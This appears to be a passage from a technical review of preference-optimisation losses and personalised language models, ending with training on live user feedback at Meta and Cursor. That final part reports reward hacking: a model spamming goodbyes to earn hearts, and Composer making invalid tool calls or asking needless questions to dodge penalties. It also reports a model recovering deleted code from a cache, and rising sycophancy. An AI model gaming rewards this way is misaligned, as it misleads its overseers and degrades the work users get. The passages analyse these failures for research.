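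LLaDA 1.5 won only 57.2% and 60.3% of its comparisons with the original model on the same prompts. This is weak evidence about the relative merits of the two losses, because LLaDA 1.5 was trained on different data, while the ELBO-KTO model was trained on the datasets that supplied the test prompts. Training a model with each loss on the same data would allow a fair comparison. Jindal and colleagues also leave tests with human judges to later work.

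### Robots that fold clothes

Robot controllers can also use diffusion, starting with a random sequence of arm movements and refining it step by step based on camera images. The difference in noise-prediction errors can serve as the implied reward, as it does for pictures.

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, compared several losses on two real robot arms that folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. They defined three folding styles for each garment and trained the robot on each style with 60 demonstrations of it, labelled as preferred, and 60 of another style, labelled as rejected. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) compares each preferred demonstration with all the rejected ones in the batch and gives more weight to those that look similar to it. Their own method, RKO, adds this kind of weighting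 to KTO. The baseline learned only from the preferred demonstrations.

The robot attempted each of the nine tasks ten times with each method. Each attempt scored up to 1, depending on how many times the robot picked up and put down the cloth correctly. The table gives averages over the three styles.

| Training | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred demonstrations only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
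| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

DPO scored below the baseline on four of the nine tasks, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently beat it on all of them. KTO's overall lead of 0.11 over DPO is larger than chance differences between attempts would usually produce, but RKO's lead over KTO is not. The team trained each method only once per task in this comparison, so luck in training could also have affected the ranking.

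KTO's lead may be unrelated to its curve. In DPO, the term $Z(x)$ cancels only if both outputs in a pair have the same input, but here the preferred and rejected demonstrations come with different camera images. This mismatch creates no extra problem for KTO, which never compares two outputs directly. The researchers also chose the folding styles themselves, so the experiment tested whether a robot can learn a given style from few examples, not whether it satisfies a particular user.

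### Safe movement

In simulated driving and similar control tasks, the policy can give the probability of each action directly, but credit assignment over time is difficult. An evaluator may label ten seconds of driving as unsafe because of one late turn.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted a human-aware loss to such labels. Their method, PreSa, gives a stretch of movement the score

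$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\tau$ is the stretch, $a_t$ is the action in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ can give later actions less weight. The reference point $z$ is the average score in the data. Separate preference pairs indicate which of two stretches did the task better. PreSa minimises the loss on these pairs while requiring that

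$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(q\,(\psi(\tau)-z)\big)\big] \ge \delta,$$

where $q$ is +1 for a safe stretch and −1 for an unsafe one. If the average falls below $\delta$, training automatically gives safety more weight. Gong and colleagues started from prospect theory, but they interpret the sigmoid in this constraint as the probability of classifying a stretch correctly, much as Jung and colleagues interpreted KTO.

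An unsafe label also counts against the careful actions, just as a thumbs down for a whole answer counts against its good parts. If the policy already strongly favours an unsafe movement, the sigmoid is so flat that training hardly corrects it, and giving safety more weight overall does little to help. Because the constraint applies to an average, good scores elsewhere can also offset the unsafe movement.

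In simulations with labels computed from known costs, PreSa kept the cost below the safety limit on 14 of the 17 tasks that Gong and colleagues report in detail. A version of Safe RLHF, which first learns separate models of reward and cost, stayed below the limit on four but made more progress on the tasks on average. Another variant merged the two kinds of feedback, labelling a stretch of behaviour good only if it was both safe and preferred. It earned very little reward, which supports keeping judgements of safety and preference separate.

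People also labelled and judged simulated driving at intersections and on U-turns. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences and 63% for Safe RLHF. With about 60 drives per method, PreSa's lead over the overall-preference policy could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Safe RLHF probably isn't.

### Does the value function carry over?

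The formula works for images, text from diffusion language models and robot movements once researchers have a stand-in for the implicit reward. The results provide much less evidence about whether the same value function describes how people judge all three.

Ethayarajh and colleagues interpreted $\beta$ as a person's attitude to risk. Experiments set it to 0.1 or 0.2 for diffusion language models, 12 for robots folding clothes and 5,000 for image generators. These values can't measure how cautious people are, because $\beta$ also has to scale very different stand-ins to a range where the sigmoid still responds.

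The best settings also don't resemble loss aversion. Li and colleagues got their best results when liked pictures made up 80% of each batch. Jindal and colleagues found that removing good answers hurt training far more than removing bad ones, even after they adjusted the weights to compensate. A simple reason is that the model can imitate a good example, whereas a bad one only rules something out. A person watching a robot fold shirts might still be loss-averse, and care far more about one torn shirt than about several neatly folded ones.

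The test proposed earlier for text would also work here, if each kind of output were measured separately. Participants could choose between a robot that always folds shirts acceptably and one that usually folds them perfectly but sometimes drops them. The same people could make equivalent choices about image generators and written advice.

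## Tests with the people a model was fitted to

Most of the tests described so far relied on AI judges, simulated users or strangers. Few researchers asked the people whose feedback had shaped a model whether they liked the result. In psychology, a finding's ecological validity is the degree to which it carries over to naturally occurring situations. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) applied the idea to systems that people talk to.

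De Vries and colleagues describe an ideal study with four steps. Researchers find people who would benefit from the system, record them using a mock-up in which a human does the machine's work, train a model on the recordings, and have people from the same group use it and say how satisfied they are. De Vries and colleagues found that most benchmarks depart from this design. Some use artificial language or invented tasks, some prime participants or allow only a single exchange, and many collect data from people who would never use the product. For example, the need to help blind people partly inspired one well-known dataset of questions about pictures, but its questions came from sighted people told to stump a smart robot.

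Personalisation requires a stricter fourth step, because the person who gave the feedback should also be the judge. The table ranks common kinds of test by how close they come to real use.

| Test | Who judges the answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with an AI judge | A language model with no particular user in mind | Whether people agree with the judge |
| Simulated user | A language model playing a particular person | Whether that person agrees |
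| Stranger's rating | Someone whose feedback the model never learned from | Whether the model suits the person it adapted to |
| Rating by the person whose feedback was used | That person, usually within minutes | Whether they would still be satisfied after weeks |
| Long-term use | That person, with their own tasks | Which feature of the system caused the effects, unless there is a control group |

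### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest test of the fourth kind described here. It builds on their 2023 PRISM dataset, whose 1,500 participants described themselves, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and then talked to chatbots. For each opening message, they saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, rating two more answers at every turn. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, about five per person. The researchers told the chatbots to stay under 50 words to limit the influence of length on the ratings.

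In September 2025, 530 of these people, born in 52 countries, came back for PRISM-X. They compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Personal training:** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the PRISM ratings with P-DPO, which learns a vector for each user.
- **Pooled training:** the same Llama model, trained with ordinary DPO on everybody's ratings together.
- **Base model:** the same Llama model without further training.
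- **Prompting:** an 8B or 70B Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.

Each participant went through four rounds: a conversation about anything they liked, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not included. In each round they typed one message, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to the models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

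Finally, participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. Under the stated rules, honest bidding was the best strategy, because anyone who bid at least the provider's cost would pay only that cost. Participants learned only afterwards that Kirk and colleagues were not actually selling subscriptions.

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base | Length of first answer, in characters |
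|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – | 306 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 |

Training on human feedback clearly helped two years after people gave it, even on a new subject, emotional wellbeing. Putting a description of the user in the prompt made the results worse.

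### How much the personal part added

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal vectors added another 1.46 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). In the final rankings, the model with personal training beat the one with pooled training 51% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference. The model with personal training beat the base model 59% of the time.

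Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis handles technical faults. These affected about 6.7% of conversations, and they affected the model with pooled training most. The 1.46-point figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the faults. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every round with a fault, the gap shrank to 0.68 points, and when they dropped every participant who had encountered one, it was 0.41. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. The small lead in first choices stayed about the same whichever way they handled the faults.

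PRISM-X also did not have participants talk to a model using someone else's vector, the kind of comparison that Maerten and colleagues made with pictures. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from differences between the P-DPO and DPO training procedures.

The personal part may have added so little because people want much the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on pooled feedback can adapt to individuals through their questions. If people with similar tastes ask about similar subjects, the model can learn which style suits which subject. Five short conversations may also be too few to learn what makes a person different. Outdated feedback is a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about the ideal AI still represented their preferences.

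These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is too little feedback, the gap should widen for people who gave more, but if people mostly share the same tastes, it should stay small. PRISM-X had too little feedback from each person to show which explanation is right. It also used an 8B model that was far from the frontier even in 2025. A stronger model might make better use of the same vectors, or it might leave less room for improvement.

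The participants were people a model had been fitted to, but the situation was still artificial. They were paid to discuss set subjects in a window with four chatbots, rather than bringing problems of their own. Only about a third of the original 1,500 took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

### Longer answers and more flattery

Length explains much of the ranking. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. If length itself caused this, the trained models' answers, which were 49 characters longer than the base model's, would have had about 1.25 times the odds of being chosen over it. The actual figures were 1.46 for personal training and 1.31 for pooled training. Prompting produced answers 44 characters shorter than the base model's, so the expected figure from length alone was 0.82, and the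 actual figure was 0.80.

When Kirk and colleagues controlled for answer length, the personally trained model's lead over the base model shrank but remained significant, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Length cannot explain the difference between the personally trained and pooled models, because their first answers were equally long on average.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the prompts were simple and the models were small by the standards of commercial assistants. However, the 70B versions scored six points lower than the 8B ones, so a lack of capability probably did not cause the poor result.

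*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised conversations, found a similar link with length in newer assistants. Answers written with access to a user profile won 62.8% of comparisons for users who express themselves freely, but only 38.1% for those who respond little. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant for which profiles helped with all five types of user, and the only one that did not systematically shorten its answers when given a profile. Across assistants, the correlation between shortening answers and losing comparisons was 0.96. A good prompting method may thus need to stop the model from shortening its answers when it is given a profile.

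To find out what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. One of these, relationship-seeking, means acting like a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The right-hand column below is the product of the first two, and estimates how much each trait would have contributed to the trained models' ratings if the associations were causal.

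| Trait | Change after training on feedback | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

More than half of this estimated gain comes from specificity, which most people would call an improvement. But training increased sycophancy and relationship-seeking slightly more than specificity, although participants rewarded them less. These figures include both trained models, so they describe training on human ratings in general and do not show that personal vectors make flattery worse. Participants also gave their ratings within minutes, and an answer that pleases someone then may not serve them well over months.

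Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their opinions. The favourite implied by which model they wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, or by how much they wrote to each model, matched their explicit judgements in only 30–39% of cases. Ratings and willingness to pay agreed with each other 72% of the time.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an assistant by how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The scores below are averages of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

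| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, recorded by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately provides the information, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Chat history scored well on usefulness but much lower on control and comfort. The participants had twice volunteered for studies that involved rating chatbots, so they may accept ratings more readily than other users.

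Written instructions are the most acceptable source, but they may not contain the information a model needs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who said they cared about a quality tended to favour models that other participants considered strong in it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text.

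Someone might sincerely ask for clear advice about a sprained ankle but not prefer the shorter sentences that a program counts as clear. Instructions can give a model the general aim, but ratings are still needed to find out which concrete features the person likes. This may partly explain why written profiles improved the prompted models so little in PRISM-X.

### Other studies with real users

Two smaller studies reported much larger gains. Volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' study preferred personalised answers over GPT-4o's 67% of the time. In *FSPO* (2025), 50 people labelled preference pairs, which the model then received as examples of their taste. Its answers won 68% of comparisons with the base model and 72% with a model given supervised fine-tuning on answers expressing diverse viewpoints.

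These results are compatible with the 51% in PRISM-X because the comparison models were different. Neither study compared its personalised model with one trained in the same way on everyone's preferences. In PRISM-X, personal training also looked better when compared with the base model. The smaller studies support the claim that a model can learn something useful from a few choices, but they don't measure how much of the benefit is specific to the person.

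The best evidence on longer use comes from *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three assistants and asked them to talk to it about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One assistant had access to earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user based on a survey, and one had no information about the user. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

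Both personalised groups noticed that the assistant knew about them, but they rated its usefulness, its competence and their closeness to it no higher than the control group did. All three ratings rose from day to day in every group, so without the control group the researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of growing familiarity for a benefit of personalisation.

On the first day, people with personalised assistants were less inclined to follow the advice. This was true even in the memory group, whose assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this assistant's prompt already contained instructions on how to personalise, which could have caused the difference.

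The study does not rule out a small benefit because it was designed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and the gap between personal and pooled training in PRISM-X was only about 0.07. Both personalised assistants relied on information in the prompt, so the trial did not test a model trained on the user's feedback. A direct test would give each person a model with their own vector, a stranger's vector or pooled training, and let them use it for their own tasks for several months.

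### Simulated twins of the participants

Studies like PRISM-X are slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users substitute for real ones by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, self-description and written wishes for AI, and asking it to play that person. In one condition, the simulated user read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

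Averaged over all participants, the four models' overall strength according to the twins correlated at 0.98 or above with their strength according to people. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The twins got the large differences between models right, but those that read the real conversations wrongly ranked pooled training above personal training, and this small difference is the one that matters for personalisation.

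They did badly for individuals. The ceiling in the table is people's own consistency, measured by how often the model someone rated highest was also the one they ranked first.

| Judge | Picked the person's favourite | Agreed on which of two models was better |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Twin that read the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
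| The same person, by another measure | 69% | about 79% |

Based on the final rankings, a program that always chose the personally trained model would have been right about a third of the time. The twins that held their own conversations did no better. The human ceiling is somewhat too high because people gave both judgements in the same sitting, and they would probably agree with themselves less often a week later.

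Part of the problem was the order in which the twins saw the models. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last one best in 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best in between 23% and 29% of rounds. Because the order was random, the twins' bias largely cancelled out over 1,855 rounds, which helps to explain how they could be right about the average and still wrong about individuals. In a study that always showed the new method first, the same bias would give that method a large lead even if it were no better than the others.

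The twins also favoured well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The twins' messages were polished and agreeable, and often repeated details from their profiles. These differences made the tested models' answers more sycophantic and more opinionated than they were with real users.

The difference grew as conversations went on. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to be followed by a more sycophantic answer, and the reverse. With the twins, a more sycophantic message was followed by a less sycophantic answer. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that escalates between user and model.

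### Better simulators

GPT-4o is far behind the models of December 2026, and a one-page profile gives a model little information for imitating someone. Richer data can help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents based on interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to a national social survey 86% as often as those people reproduced their own answers later. Another set of twins, based on more than 500 answers per person, reached about 88% by a similar measure but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. The PRISM-X twins reached 47% and 58% of people's own consistency. Answering survey questions is a different task, though, and a simulator cannot determine from someone's opinions which of two chatbot answers they will enjoy.

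*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) changed the training instead. Models that learn to copy people's messages pick up their tone but often get their opinions wrong. HumanLM therefore describes the person's likely state of mind, such as their goal, emotion or stance, before it writes a reply. During training, an AI judge scores each description by how well it fits what the real person wrote, and GRPO raises the probability of descriptions and replies with high scores.

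On data from 26,000 users, HumanLM's replies matched the real ones with an average score of 13.2%, which is very low but better than the 10.4% of the best alternative. In a live test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions. They judged HumanLM's version the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance.

It may also not carry over to other settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop on the same 165 tasks. It combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A version of HumanLM trained on opinions scored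 46.9, probably in part because it had not learned to follow the instructions for such a role.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. GPT-5 scored 72.4, slightly less than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most general-purpose simulators were too cooperative, volunteering information early and seldom complaining. As a result, the customer-service agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. It took a first step towards reducing them by combining simulators with complementary behaviour.

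None of these studies tested whether a newer simulator can predict which personalised model a particular person will prefer. Kirk and colleagues released both the human and the simulated data, so researchers could give a current model the same conversations and profiles and see how far it gets from 40% towards 69%. They would need to shuffle the order of the models and repeat each judgement, and they should check separately whether the simulator can tell personal from pooled training. Even a simulator that passed would have been tested only on conversations that real people had already held.

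## Learning from users in live products

Participants in a study judge the answers that researchers show them. A company with millions of users can also train on what people do with its product, by repeating a loop:

1. Serve a version of the model to users.
2. Record their reactions, such as a thumbs up or the deletion of code the model wrote.
3. Convert the reactions into rewards.
4. Update the model.
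5. Check the new version on benchmarks.
6. Serve it and start again.

Lanchantin and colleagues' online training also used fresh answers, but a fixed reward model scored them. If that model gives long answers higher scores, it will still do so after a thousand training updates. In a live product, users react to the new answers and may tire of long ones, but the developer has to rely on whatever reactions the product records.

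### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's AI assistant can give a message a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more hearts. They chose hearts because, of the reactions they compared, hearts had the strongest positive association with people still using the assistant in their second week. That may only be because people who enjoy the assistant are more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

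They collected a million messages, raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8B Llama model to predict from the conversation whether a message had received one. Because these labels are unpaired, they also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs. On a public dataset, discarding one answer from every pair lowered accuracy by only about 3%.

The classifier's scores predicted well how the frequency of hearts from users would change in live tests. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in the live tests.

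They then used the score as a reward for a 70B Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

| Weight on hearts | Live heart rate | Predicted heart score | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
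|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 (a 9.7% rise) and 1,280 (a 28% rise). The analysis treats every message as independent, although one person may give many hearts. The 28% rise is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this. The 9.7% rise has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19%, and it would no longer be significant if repeat reactions increased the variance by a sixth.

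The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear.

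Ending conversations early could also inflate the result, because the rate of hearts is calculated per message. If each person gave the same number of hearts but sent 22% fewer messages, the rate would rise by 28%. Han and colleagues don't report how many messages each user sent, how long the test ran or whether people came back afterwards. They also found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a warm but wrong answer about a sprained ankle could score well. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave this to later work.

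### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor is a code editor with its own AI models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported the editor's new name on 30 November. Both systems described here predate the sale.

Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

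$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show it only if $p$ is above 25%. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on desirable and undesirable outputs would give KTO the same threshold. In Tab's case the designers chose the threshold directly, without measuring how much a bad suggestion annoys people. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

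Training follows the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. The formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy. This is a mathematical reason for fresh data, unlike Humanline's account based on human perception. Cursor therefore served each new version to users and collected the data for the next update within one and a half to two hours.

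The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, the new model would show 79 in the same situations, and users would still accept about 30 but reject only 49 instead of 70.

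Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a training loop that can release a new version every five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and checks the result on internal benchmarks. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

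Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, test durations or margins of error for these figures. They don't say how long an edit had to survive, how they identified dissatisfied messages, or exactly which reactions counted towards the reward. Faster replies alone may also have pleased users. The much longer *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) documents training in simulated coding sessions but does not describe the live loop.

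They are more open about two cases of reward hacking. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Negative rewards made failed attempts with valid calls less likely, but invalid calls received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

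In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

### What a reaction measures

A heart requires two things: the user has to like the message and also bother to react. For an answer $y$,

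$$P(\text{heart}\,|\,y) = P(\text{liked}\,|\,y)\times P(\text{heart}\,|\,\text{liked},\,y).$$

Suppose 90% of users like a correct answer about a sprained ankle, and one in 1,000 of those users gives it a heart. Only 60% like a cheerful goodbye, but three in 1,000 of those users give it a heart. The goodbye then earns twice as many hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies these unequal chances of a reaction as a source of bias, and adds that missing feedback is not negative feedback. Han and colleagues' classifier treated every message without a heart as a negative example, including most of the messages users were happy with.

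According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users who click thumbs up or down are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points off. For example, if 80% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate, only 40% of the ratings will be positive.

How a system treats missing feedback can determine what the model learns. Neither Meta's reward nor Cursor's measured whether a question was useful. Meta counted the absence of a heart as a negative label, and users seldom gave hearts to questions, so its model asked fewer of them. Cursor's model asked too many because asking a question avoided the penalty for bad code.

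Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, reached a more cautious conclusion than Han and colleagues, also at Meta. They developed 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs up, and found them unsuitable as direct rewards for four reasons:

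- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate only the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A similar problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions, so the classifier can score the topic instead of the answer.
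- The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues therefore used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, and the predicted reactions only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Programmers' responses to suggested code are less ambiguous than a heart reaction, but they still depend on more than the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that JetBrains' users accept about 30% of the completions they see, and that developers often accept code and check it later. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance varies with the pause between suggestions and with the version of the editor. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that, with the same model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions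 when the editor stopped showing ignored ones again. Whether an edit stays in the code, which Cursor measures for Composer, is a better sign of quality because the programmer has had more time to find mistakes, although bad code can also survive because nobody has read it.

### How the model changes its own data

Each new version of a model also changes what the company can observe. If Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, users can't accept or reject them there, so the log contains no evidence that Tab should start again. The model has to keep making some suggestions at random to collect that evidence.

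Preference data can also become outdated quickly. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 and tested it on the annotators' later conversations with the characters. It picked the preferred reply 50 to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A version also trained on the later data was right 63 to 67% of the time. In a live test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

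A model can also amplify its own habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis in an answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the trained model imitated the earlier messages in each conversation. When training repeats on live conversations, the model's new messages become part of the next round's prompts, which can reinforce the habit.

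### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live users gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, cheating just raises the score, whereas people trying to get work done notice when the product gets worse.

Nie and colleagues' results with the twelfth version of their model support this argument. Their reward model scored the new version's answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high win rate, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. There was also a warning sign offline, where the win rate was only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting.

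Meta's goodbyes are a counterexample, because real users gave more hearts to the model that exploited the reward. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading the model's answers. At Cursor, monitoring revealed that the model was asking too many clarifying questions, and the reward gave it no reason to stop. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition". That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture this.

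Live measures can also miss ordinary faults. While developing the Copilot model, Microsoft's testers found that it sometimes inserted code in the wrong place, which neither the existing benchmarks nor the live experiments had detected. Automated monitoring tools can catch cheating in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company used such tools to find that a model asked to rebuild deleted code had recovered part of it from a leftover cache file.

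Users are therefore likely to expose hacks that annoy them enough to change something the company records, but less likely to expose hacks that please them or cause harm only later, such as a security flaw in working code. Cursor could test its claim by giving a small group of consenting users a version with a known, harmless hack and measuring how long it takes to detect the hack from the live data.

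### One model for all users

Meta trains its heart classifier, and Cursor its two models, on feedback pooled from all users. Unless a company corrects for how much each person uses the product, frequent users have more influence. A programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day contributes 100 times as many labels as one who sees ten. If the two want different things, the update favours the programmer who sees more suggestions.

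Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a live test of a model whose weights it updates separately for each user or organisation from their reactions. There are research prototypes:

- *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers per user and updates them as feedback arrives. Updating only these numbers worked well for users with long histories but helped less when each round contained only a few examples. The tests used benchmark data.
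- *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit record of a user's preferences and revises it when they change.
- *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updates a personal agent's weights while its user is away. Its test covered four days with one synthetic user.

The shortage of data that limited PRISM-X would also limit live training for individuals, and more severely if the training relied on hearts. If users give hearts to 0.1% of messages, someone who receives 20 messages a day would give about seven hearts a year. Accepted code or follow-up messages, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used, would provide far more feedback per person.

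### Missing live comparisons of losses

There also appears to be no published live test that compares KTO with another human-aware loss. In the closest test, Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with online DPO, starting from the same model and training data. GRPO raised their measure of how regularly people used the characters by 1.52% more than online DPO did. They attribute this to GRPO learning from the scores of all the sampled answers, so the result is weak evidence about the value function. The rewards also came from annotators' preferences. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a week-long live test at Baidu of DPO trained on predicted clicks, but the baseline was supervised fine-tuning.

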